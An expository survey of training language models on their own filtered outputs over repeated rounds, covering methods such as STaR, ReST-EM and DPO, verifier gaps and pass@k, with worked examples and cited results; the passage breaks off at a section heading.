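# Training language models on their own outputs in repeated rounds: whether later data are better than the first

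## How a model is trained on its own outputs, round by round

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers usually teach such a model a new skill by training it on examples that people wrote. Good examples are expensive, and in hard mathematics or programming few people can write them at all. So developers often let the model write its own. It answers a large set of problems, some check throws out the bad answers, and the developers train the model on the rest. Then the improved model answers the problems again. The training examples that come out of this process are self-generated data, and one cycle of generating, checking and training is a round. (Papers also write "iteration", and some start counting at 0.)

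In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as a repeated process, without continuous human supervision, in which each round builds on the one before and supplies stronger training signals to the next. Whether later rounds do supply stronger signals is less settled than the definition suggests. Third-round data may be better than first-round data, or they may be much the same and take extra effort to produce. In the second case, a developer would do as well to sample more answers from the original model and train on those.

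### One round, step by step

ReST-EM, a method from Google DeepMind, is a simple version of the loop. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers and to a smaller set of programming problems.

A round starts with sampling. At each position the model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. A setting called temperature, γ, controls how much chance enters the draw. If token *i* has score *z*, its probability is

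$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\gamma}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 81% at 0.7 and more than 99% at 0.2. Answers are therefore nearly identical at a low temperature, and become more varied but contain more mistakes as it rises. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem at a temperature of 0.7.

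The solutions then go through a verifier, which is anything that selects which ones to keep. For mathematics, Singh and colleagues used an answer key and kept a solution if its final answer matched. They also kept at most ten solutions per problem, because easy problems yield far more correct solutions than hard ones and would otherwise make up most of the training set.

Fine-tuning comes next: further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a kept solution *y* to a problem *x*, the training procedure computes the loss

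$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. The loss is small when the model already gives each token of the solution a high probability, so lowering it makes the kept solutions more likely. Rejected solutions play no part. The fine-tuned model then answers the same 7,500 problems, and the second round begins.

The loop is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that training only on correct solutions approximates a reinforcement-learning update with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the zero removes every failed attempt from the update. Online reinforcement learning keeps drawing fresh samples from the model as it changes, whereas in this loop the model that writes the data stays frozen for a whole round. This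 takes less compute for large models and produces a separate dataset each round, so one can compare datasets across rounds.

### One problem through two rounds

Suppose a model is asked how many bags a baker fills after baking 4 trays of 12 rolls, selling 30 and packing the rest in bags of 6. The right answer is 3. The table shows eight sampled answers from each of two rounds, and its counts are invented.

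| Reasoning | Final answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 rolls, less 30 leaves 18, and 18 ÷ 6 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 48 rolls fill 8 bags, 30 rolls fill 5, and 8 − 5 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 ÷ 6 = 8, forgetting the rolls sold | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Stops at the 18 rolls left over | 18 | 1 | 0 |

In round one, three solutions match the answer key, including one whose reasoning is nonsense but happens to give 3. Checking answers against the key can't detect this. The developers fine-tune the model on these three solutions together with correct solutions to thousands of other problems, most of which work forward one step at a time. In round two, the model gets the baker's problem right six times out of eight, nearly always by working step by step. The lucky rounding still appears, but the neat method of counting in bags no longer does.

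A harder problem from the same set, on which all eight first-round attempts failed, contributes nothing to the first round's training data. If the fine-tuned model then solves it once in eight attempts, that solution enters the data in round two. Much of the hope for later rounds rests on the model solving problems that it failed to solve in earlier ones.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

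Papers on the subject report two numbers, pass@1 and pass@k, that can move in opposite directions. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which a single sample from the model passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@1 is the average of these probabilities, 0.36. With 100 samples, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is practically 1 for the two easier problems and 0.39 for the hardest, so pass@100 is 0.80. If training then shifted the three probabilities to 0.99, 0.6 and 0, pass@1 would rise to 0.53 because the model would solve the two easier problems more reliably, but pass@100 would fall to 0.67 because it could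 no longer solve the hardest.

In practice nobody knows p, and putting the observed success rate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random handful of k out of the n contains a correct answer. For the baker's problem in round one, with n = 8, c = 3 and k = 2, it comes to 0.64. The formula assumes, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, that every sample is an independent draw from the model. Temperature matters too: for one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found 0.2 best for pass@1 and 0.8 best for pass@100.

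### Training on pairs, and the distance from a reference model

Fine-tuning on correct solutions throws the failures away. Preference training uses them. In the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, each training example is a pair: a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and compares both with their probabilities under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. With π for the model in training, the loss on one pair is

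$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. To run DPO in rounds, developers sample new answers from the latest model and form new pairs.

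The reference model is used to limit how far the trained model changes. DPO has the same goal as older methods, which maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two models. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.37. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without a penalty the model may end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

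The best possible model under this goal gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reward stays fixed and the model from round one becomes the reference for round two, the multiplier applies twice, and the result is exactly what a single round with half the β would have given. In theory, then, the second round only loosens the penalty. Real training never matches this ideal, because it uses a limited number of samples and training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. Any benefit of a second round beyond that of a looser penalty has to come from this mismatch.

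### Where the method comes from

The earliest precursor of this method is self-training, in which a classifier labels unlabelled examples and then trains on its own labels, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) cites Scudder (1965) for the technique and Yarowsky (1995) for an early use on language.

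Expert iteration came from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a fast neural network, the apprentice, to imitate a slow tree search, the expert, at the game of Hex. The trained apprentice then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger and gave the apprentice better play to imitate. Later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts, and the final program won 75% of its games against a former champion program at equal search effort. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used an independently developed version of the same idea. The analogy with language models is loose, because most language-model versions replace the search with plain sampling and a filter, while a search in Hex plays simulated games to the end, when the winner is known from the rules.

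STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied the loop to written reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on tasks that included 7,473 grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers checked it against an answer key. After 36 rounds, the model solved 10.1% of the test problems, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained to give answers directly. Only a quarter of the training problems ever supplied data. For problems the model failed, the researchers also tried giving it the correct answer as a hint and asking for a justification, then deleting the hint from the training example. That raised the result to 10.7%. STaR remains a standard baseline, including in *EpiCaR* (2026), which finds that it often improves accuracy but makes calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success, much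 worse.

ReST dealt with machine translation, a task with no answer key. Gulcehre and colleagues scored each sampled translation with a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. A "Grow" step generates a dataset of translations, and several "Improve" steps then train the model on those that score above a threshold, which rises with each step. Here, one round means one Grow step and its Improve steps. A second round raised the reward score by 5.3 points out of 100 on a German–English benchmark and by 0.8 on an English–Chinese one, but human raters gave the highest ratings to the model trained for one round. Later the same year, ReST-EM simplified the method for tasks with right and wrong answers.

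### Four design choices

| Method | Restart or continue | Replace or accumulate | Verifier | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Restart | Both versions tried | Tree search | New positions from self-play |
| STaR | Restart | Replace | Answer key | Fixed |
| ReST | Continue | New samples plus the original human data | Reward model | Fixed |
| ReST-EM | Restart | Replace | Answer key or program tests | Fixed |

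Each round can start again from the original model or continue training the previous round's model. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues did so to keep the model close to its starting point. The choice also affects what one can conclude from a result. With restarts, the third-round model has trained only on third-round data, so comparing it with the first-round model is partly a comparison of datasets. If training continues from round to round, the third-round model has also trained for longer than the first-round model.

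Each round can either replace earlier data or add to them. Anthony and colleagues compared the two approaches in Hex. One version made a new set of 243,000 moves in each round and discarded the old one. Two others added smaller batches more often, with one keeping the most recent 243,000 moves and the other keeping everything. Both were clearly stronger than the first version, and keeping everything worked slightly better. Part of their advantage comes from more frequent updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping old data. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the human translations in the mixture to guard against model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on generated text.

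The verifier can be an answer key, program tests, a reward model, a majority vote among the model's answers, or the model's own judgement. The generation-verification gap measures how much the average quality of the model's outputs rises when the verifier filters them. In the first round of the baker's problem, 38% of the answers are right before filtering with the answer key and 100% after, a gap of 62 points. If quality means sound reasoning, it rises from 25% to 67%. A majority vote would do harm in this round because the most common answer, 8, is wrong, and training on it as the pseudo-label would reinforce the mistake. In round two the majority is right, but even the perfect answer key adds only 25 points because there are fewer errors to remove.

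A fixed set of problems is easy to check but also easy to exhaust. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes its own coding tasks, solves them, and runs the code to validate both task and solution. Writing new tasks removes the limit of a fixed set, but it makes rounds harder to compare because the later data come from different problems.

### Four meanings of "better data"

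*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three properties of a dataset that people often conflate: correctness, variety and complexity. Its review of the literature suggests that correctness mainly helps a model on problems like those it trained on, variety helps on unfamiliar ones, and a suitable level of complexity helps on both. In repeated rounds, the aspect of complexity that mostly matters is how well the data cover hard problems. How much the current model can still learn from the data is a fourth property, and it depends as much on the model as on the data.

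All four changed between the baker's two rounds. Correctness rose from two soundly reasoned solutions out of three to five out of six. Coverage rose because the harder problem was added. Variety fell from two sound methods to one. The model could learn little more from the five step-by-step solutions, because a solution it already assigns a high probability has a low loss and barely changes the weights. Zelikman and colleagues suspected the same of their data, at least in the first round. They thought the solutions produced without hints were the ones the model was most confident in, and gave a weaker training signal than the hinted ones.

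Real experiments also show this trade-off between covering more questions and keeping the reasoning correct. On a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR's hints raised the share of training questions with a usable solution from 70% to 87%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. But when Singh and colleagues tried hints in preliminary tests, they got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. Sampling at a higher temperature carries the same risk. Zelikman and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 produced worse models, because more answers were right by luck. Singh and colleagues used 0.7 successfully, possibly because their models were much stronger.

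### Three views and the questions that divide them

Zelikman and colleagues describe a loop in which a model that reasons better produces better training data, and training on that data further improves its reasoning. If they are right, stopping after one round loses most of the method's benefit.

Another view is that the loop runs out of new information, because the model can only write what it already has some chance of writing and the verifier can only choose among those outputs. Zelikman and colleagues saw this limit and introduced hints because, without them, improvement ends once the model stops solving new problems.

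A third view holds that most of the gain comes from extra training. The effects of extra training and new data are easy to confuse in STaR, where the first round trained for 40 steps and each later round for 20% more than the one before. By round 30 the model was training for 7,912 steps, almost 200 times as many as in the first. Some of the progress over those rounds may have little to do with which model wrote the solutions in the dataset.

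The views part on four questions.

1. Do the data measurably improve from round to round, and in which of the four properties? The first view expects steady improvement, and the second expects it to fade once the model has solved what it can reach.
2. Does another round beat the same effort spent on first-round data? The third view says it mostly does not, and only an experiment with equal samples and equal training can tell.
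3. Does a rising score still mean rising quality after repeated selection? The alternative is reward overfitting, where the training score goes up through memorised problems or a flawed verifier and real quality does not follow. The first view depends on this staying small.
4. What happens to everything the verifier does not check? Such changes are drift, and they include lost variety, forgotten skills and unwanted traits that pass from one round's model to the next. Even if later data are more correct, enough drift could make the first round's data the better choice.

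## The case that a better model produces better training data

The most formal argument for repeating the loop treats each round as a step of expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical method that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. Singh and colleagues use this argument to justify ReST-EM.

### Why the success rate should never fall

Take one problem *x*. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes the answer *y*, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the verifier accepts *y* and 0 if it doesn't. The chance *s* that one sample succeeds is the sum of r(x,y)p(y|x) over all answers. Training should raise *s*, but nobody can add up that sum over every possible text. Expectation-maximisation works on a lower bound instead. For any probability distribution q over answers,

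$$\log s = \log \sum_y q(y|x)\,\frac{r(x,y)\,p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y|x) \log \frac{r(x,y)\,p(y|x)}{q(y|x)} = L(p,q)$$

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

A round raises L in two moves. Sampling and filtering hold the model fixed and choose the best q, which is

$$q(y|x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,p(y|x)}{s}$$

Rejected answers drop to zero, and accepted answers keep their odds relative to one another. With this q, the fraction inside the logarithm equals *s* for every accepted answer, so L equals log *s* exactly. Fine-tuning then holds q fixed and changes the model. The only part of L that depends on the model is the average log-probability of the accepted answers, so raising L is the same as lowering the fine-tuning loss. Writing p with a subscript for the round gives

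$$\log s_t = L(p_t, q_t) \;\le\; L(p_{t+1}, q_t) \;\le\; \log s_{t+1}$$

and the success rate never falls.

If the answer counts in the first round of the baker's problem reflected the model's true probabilities, *s* would be 3/8 and q would give each of the three accepted answers a probability of 1/3. A model that copied q exactly would then be right every time after one round, and a second round would change nothing because there would be no wrong answers to filter out. The derivation is therefore a weak argument for many rounds. Later rounds can improve the model only because real training doesn't copy q exactly.

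This guarantee has several limits. The derivation assumes that q contains every acceptable answer in the right proportion, but 32 samples may contain none of them. It also assumes that the new model fits the filtered answers at least as well as the old model did. Singh and colleagues restart from the base model in each round and stop training when the reward on a separate validation set stops improving, which does not ensure such a fit. Success means only that the verifier accepts the answer, so the baker's lucky rounding gets full credit. The guarantee also covers only the average over the training problems. The model may still get worse on some of them, or on problems outside the set, as happened in the second round of their programming experiments.

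### Bringing harder problems within reach

A stronger case for later rounds is that each round draws a limited number of samples per problem, so a better model can solve problems that the earlier one missed. Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 32 samples is correct is 1 − 0.98³², or about 0.48, so roughly half of such problems add no correct solutions to the first round's data. If training on easier problems raises the rate to 6%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.94³², or about 0.86. Out of 1,000 such problems, the next round's data would cover about 860 instead of 480.

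Practice on easy problems can have this effect because hard problems share steps with them. If a model gets each step right 38% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a four-step solution about 2% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 49%, it completes the solution about 6% of the time. The same gain per step multiplies the success rate by more when the solution is longer. Singh and colleagues found gains at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model answered correctly less than a quarter of the time.

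But more samples can also make up for a low success rate. Drawing 96 samples from the original model at 2% also gives a chance of 0.86, so tripling the success rate is worth about three times as many samples, and a developer could pay for those instead. But if a few rounds raise the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%, matching 32 samples from the later model takes about 3,200 from the first. The view is therefore strongest for problems that the first model almost never solves, provided that training on other problems helps with them at all.

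An experiment in *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, suggests that such problems are useful for training. The developers trained a smaller test model with online reinforcement learning in two stages. In the second stage, they switched to problems that the model had failed in all of 8 attempts but had solved at least once in 512. Its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, kept rising, while the score in a comparison run that stayed with moderately hard problems levelled off. The two runs differed in their problems and not in which model wrote the solutions, so the experiment supports the value of coverage and only indirectly the value of later rounds.

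### A feedback loop with a ceiling

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, turn the argument about limited samples into a guarantee. They start from the same oddity as above: with unlimited samples, one round would be enough, which doesn't match practice. In their version of the loop, each round draws *n* questions and samples one answer to each. If V is the average success rate before and after a round, then with high probability

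$$V_{t+1} \;\ge\; 1 - \gamma - \frac{K}{c\,\sqrt{n\,(V_t - \varepsilon)}}$$

*n*(V − ε) is a cautious estimate of how many correct answers the round yields, where ε is a small allowance for bad luck that shrinks as *n* grows. This creates a feedback loop in which a better model gets more answers accepted, which shrinks the last term, and a smaller last term guarantees a better model.

K grows with the number of models that training could end up choosing. The proof assumes that this number is finite and that one of these models reproduces the filtered answers' distribution exactly. The constants c and γ limit how much the success rate may vary between questions. All but a fraction γ of the questions must have a success rate of at least c times the average, even as the model changes, which is a strong condition. If the model can solve half of the questions and has almost no chance on the rest,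 γ is about a half and the guarantee can't exceed 50%. The problems from the previous argument, which the first model almost never solves, mostly belong to this fraction. In this theory, later rounds mainly increase the number of correct examples.

This example uses invented constants, with γ set to 0.05, ε ignored, and *n* chosen so that the last term is 0.2/√V. The table shows the guaranteed success rate over four rounds and compares it with the rate after a single round on four times as many questions.

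| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | One round, 4 × the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 67% | 71% | 71% | 73% |
| 6% | 13% | 40% | 63% | 70% | 54% |

The guarantee rises quickly and then stops just above 71% for any model that starts between 5% and 71%. A model that starts at 4% gets no guarantee, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from. One that starts at 90% gets a guarantee below its starting point. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop suits tasks of moderate difficulty, and that a larger budget widens the range. In this example, four times as many questions per round would widen it to 1–84%.

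The last column bears on whether to run another round. Four rounds and one large round use the same number of questions. The large round has the better guarantee when the model starts with a 20% success rate, but the four rounds are clearly better when it starts at 6%. The guarantee depends on the number of correct answers in the final training set, so splitting the questions across rounds helps only if the success rate rises by a larger factor than the one by which each round shrinks. The theory therefore supports repeated rounds when the model starts out weak at the task, but gives little reason for them when it is already fairly capable.

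Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't prove that the loop is inherently limited, as they describe it, because the formula is only a lower bound and accuracy could keep rising after the bound stops. Their experiments are better evidence of a limit. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B went from 27.5% to 28.7%, 29.8% and 30.7% over three rounds. On an easier set of mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 37.0% to 46.0%, 51.0% and 54.4%. Gains mostly shrank with each round, and models that started with very low or very high accuracy didn't improve. One went from 3.0% to 2.7%, and another from 97.9% to 96.7%.

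The number of questions per round mattered as much as difficulty. With 600 questions per round instead of 2,400, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 21.6% in the first round and had recovered only to 23.5% by the third. The same experiments also allow a rough comparison between adding rounds and adding samples. One round with up to four attempts per question reached 29.0%, and three rounds with a single attempt each reached 30.7%. This favours more rounds for a similar amount of sampling, although the three-round model was also fine-tuned three times.

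The curriculum in the title starts with the easiest problems and moves up one level each round. The theory compares this schedule with one that draws every round from an even mixture of all levels. It assumes that the levels keep their order of difficulty for every model in the loop, and that a model with success rate V on level *i* succeeds on the next level at a rate of at least V × (i/(i+1))^β. With β at 0.4, a model that solves 80% of level 1 solves at least 61% of level 2, so it begins the harder round with plenty of correct answers. If the steps in difficulty between levels are tiny, the curriculum barely differs from the mixture, but if they are too large, the model begins each new level with almost no correct answers.

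Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on ten types of mathematics problem, varying how strictly they limited each round to its own level of difficulty. A partly staged schedule did best on nine of the ten. For one kind of arithmetic, it beat the even mixture by 17.1 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for strict staging. For finding the nearest integer root, strict staging was 6.6 points worse than the mixture. In a separate task about shortest paths in a network, the curriculum began to do better only at around 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. When a curriculum works, later data are better partly because the developer chose harder questions and partly because the model has become able to answer them.

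### When the model also writes and checks the problems

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) have the improved model write questions as well as answer them. They start from a small Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, and supply only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question on the topic and a worked solution. A copy called the student then attempts the question without seeing the solution. Another copy, the teacher, has the solution in its prompt and predicts the next token at each point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After every training step, the teacher's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's.

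The procedure first keeps only questions for which the model reaches the same answer when it solves the question again and when it solves a paraphrase. It then discards any question that the student answers as expected on every attempt, since the student has little left to learn from it. The set of remaining questions therefore changes as the student changes.

Sick and colleagues argue that a stronger teacher helps the next round in three ways. It gives more accurate targets for the student's tokens, it writes better problems and solutions, and it makes fewer mistakes when it checks them. Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rise and then flatten:

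| Rounds | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 37.5 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 |

Repeated runs of the seven-round version varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the rise is real and the later dip is small. The cause of the rise is less clear, because the weights carry over from round to round and later models have therefore also trained for longer and on more questions. The method allows either the current teacher or a frozen copy of the original model to write the questions. Comparing the two would have separated the effect of better data from that of more training, but Sick and colleagues don't report that comparison.

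Their other experiments give mixed evidence. Hiding the worked solution from the teacher cuts the gain from 10.2 points to 3.1, so most of the gain depends on the content of the generated data, though almost a third does not. Using the newest student directly as the teacher, with no averaging, gives 38.1%, hardly better than no training. A more recent teacher is evidently no better if the noise from each batch of training feeds straight into the next set of targets.

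The size of the gain also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The figures above are for answers without written reasoning. With reasoning, the same model scores 69.9% on MMLU before self-training and 71.1% after. Much of the 10-point gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer immediately what it could already work out. On grade-school word problems, however, accuracy with reasoning rose from 72.7% to 80.9%. The self-check is also a weak point, because it passes mistakes that the model makes consistently.

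### Retraining an earlier model on a later model's answers

Developers of large models use a slightly different form of the idea. They improve a model by reinforcement learning, use it to generate a new fine-tuning set, and train an earlier version of the model on that set. They then apply more reinforcement learning to the resulting model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-documented case. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, first trained its base model by reinforcement learning alone. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1-Zero then wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand prompts. The team kept the correct, readable ones and used another model and human annotators to tidy them. Fine-tuning the base model on this small set and then applying reinforcement learning produced a stronger intermediate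 model. That model wrote a much larger set, which was filtered to about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set, and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the small set | 59.0 | 57.5 |
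| The same, after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the large set | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The two fine-tuned versions share a base model, and the one trained on the later data performed far better. But the later dataset was also more than a hundred times larger, and DeepSeek attributes the earlier version's weak AIME result to its small dataset. Stronger evidence is that the model fine-tuned on the larger dataset did at least as well on both tests as the checkpoint that wrote its reasoning data, so filtering that data and starting again from the base model lost no performance on either. However, the final model scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 78.8% against 88.1%.

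Part of the appeal is that once a strong checkpoint exists, collecting its answers takes relatively little compute. DeepSeek spent 101,000 GPU-hours training R1-Zero, 41,000 training R1 and only 5,000 creating the fine-tuning data.

Other developers have adopted variants. For tasks such as web search and software repair, where reinforcement learning is slow, *GLM-4.5* describes training a model until progress levelled off, replacing the original fine-tuning answers with the trained model's own, fine-tuning again and resuming reinforcement learning on harder tasks. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a similar loop for models that also take images, in which good examples from reinforcement-learning checkpoints are added to the fine-tuning set. In *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a new answer replaces the old one only if a reward model scores it higher. The retrained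 model is also used to select the next problems for reinforcement learning, keeping those it solves sometimes but not always.

Reports from 2026 follow the same principle but differ in the details. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using specially trained expert models to improve the fine-tuning data for coding and agent tasks, and keeping only mathematics and science problems that were hard for an earlier model, GLM-4.7. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for mathematics, coding and other fields, each fine-tuned and then improved by reinforcement learning. A single new model then learns from all of them by matching their token probabilities on text that it writes itself, much as the student does in On-Policy Self-Training.

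This shows that experienced teams find a stronger checkpoint's answers worth collecting. It is weaker evidence that the checkpoint's strength accounts for the gains, because the amount of data, the filters and the problems usually change at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's gains from this phase of training to tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to check. Its developers call the training method standard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the repeated cycle as the norm for the strongest models but recommends a single pass for smaller budgets, on the grounds that little is lost by skipping the repeats.

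## The case that the loop runs out of new information

Every argument for later rounds depends on the filter that selects which answers to train on. If the answers it keeps are no better than the model's unfiltered answers, training on them can't teach the model which answers are right. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much filtering improves a model's answers, and found that when a model judged its own work, the improvement almost disappeared within a few rounds.

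### How much one round can gain

The generation-verification gap in round t is how much filtering raises the average quality of the model's answers, for example the share that are correct. In symbols, it is J(f̃ₜ) − J(fₜ), where J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, fₜ is the round-t model, and f̃ₜ is that model with its answers filtered.

Fine-tuning copies the filtered answers only imperfectly, so let ε be the most by which the new model's quality can differ from theirs. The improvement over the round splits into two parts:

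$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) = \underbrace{J(\tilde f_t) - J(f_t)}_{\text{gap}} + \underbrace{J(f_{t+1}) - J(\tilde f_t)}_{\text{at least } -\varepsilon} \;\ge\; \text{gap} - \varepsilon$$

The gain from a round therefore differs from the gap by at most the fitting error. If the gap is zero, filtering adds nothing to the expected gain, and any change in quality comes from imperfect fitting.

For a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, the gap on a single problem is easy to work out. Suppose the model succeeds with probability *s*, and the verifier accepts right answers at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *b*. Then

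$$\text{gap} = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b} - s = \frac{s(1-s)(a-b)}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

In the first round of the baker's problem, the share of right answers, *s*, was 3/8. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would raise that share from 37.5% to 54.5%, a gap of 17 points. The gap is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, because filtering can't change the share. It is also zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (*a* = *b*), however many mistakes the model still makes.

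Filtering with an answer key keeps every right final answer and no wrong ones, so the gap is 1 − *s*. This gap stays above zero as long as the model makes mistakes on problems that it sometimes solves. When a model judges its own answers, the gap can reach zero much sooner.

### Models that judge their own answers

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that STaR also used, with four models from the Qwen-1.5 family. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed each one, giving a short justification before labelling the solution correct or incorrect. The table shows the models' results before any training.

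| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 3.6 |

These gaps start small. Almost half of the 7B model's answers were wrong, yet its own filter raised accuracy by only four points. After two or three rounds, the gap was close to zero for all four models. The larger models didn't take noticeably longer to reach that point, so this experiment doesn't support the idea that a stronger model can keep the loop going for more rounds. On a harder set of competition mathematics problems, the gap closed within four rounds.

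The method of judging also mattered. When the 7B model scored each solution by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without writing a justification, its first gap was larger, at about 7 points, but fell almost to zero after one round. A verifier that gains more in the first round may run out of useful signal sooner.

Some of the first-round gain came from learning the answer format rather than from better mathematics. The 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gap, which the bound allows only if the new model does better than the filtered answers it learned from. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the strict scoring rule, which counted a final answer only if it appeared in the required form. A more lenient rule accepted other forms. The two scores differed before training but agreed after one round. A model can learn the format only once, so this effect makes the first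 round look better than later ones for a reason unrelated to data quality. Comparisons between rounds should use the lenient score or start from a model that already knows the format.

As the gap closed, pass@k on GSM8K rose with each round for small k but fell for large k. The trained model could no longer solve some problems that the original 7B model could solve given enough attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model fails to identify correct answers that it rarely generates, and so converges on wrong ones.

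Song and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the 7B model's judgement with two other verifiers. Pass@k no longer fell for large k when the dataset's correct answers were the verifier, but it still fell with the 72B model, because that model also accepted some wrong answers and the 7B model came to concentrate on them. The loss therefore came from wrong verdicts. Song and colleagues report only pass@k for these runs, so the runs don't show whether accuracy would have kept rising for longer with correct labels.

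Another of their experiments suggests why a gap might shrink as a model gets better. They paired models of different sizes, with one writing answers and the other judging them. With the other model held fixed, a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. Each round of the loop trains the model to write answers but not to judge them, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones it can't detect.

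*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the same plateau in several other small models and suggests that the model may be converging on particular answers. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with correct labels, while a 1-billion-parameter model often made correct solutions wrong when it revised them. A 4-billion-parameter model improved through self-training on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but it struggled to produce a useful training signal for puzzles with six to eight. Without labels, the loop helped most on problems close to those the model could already check.

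### Tasks with no gap to begin with

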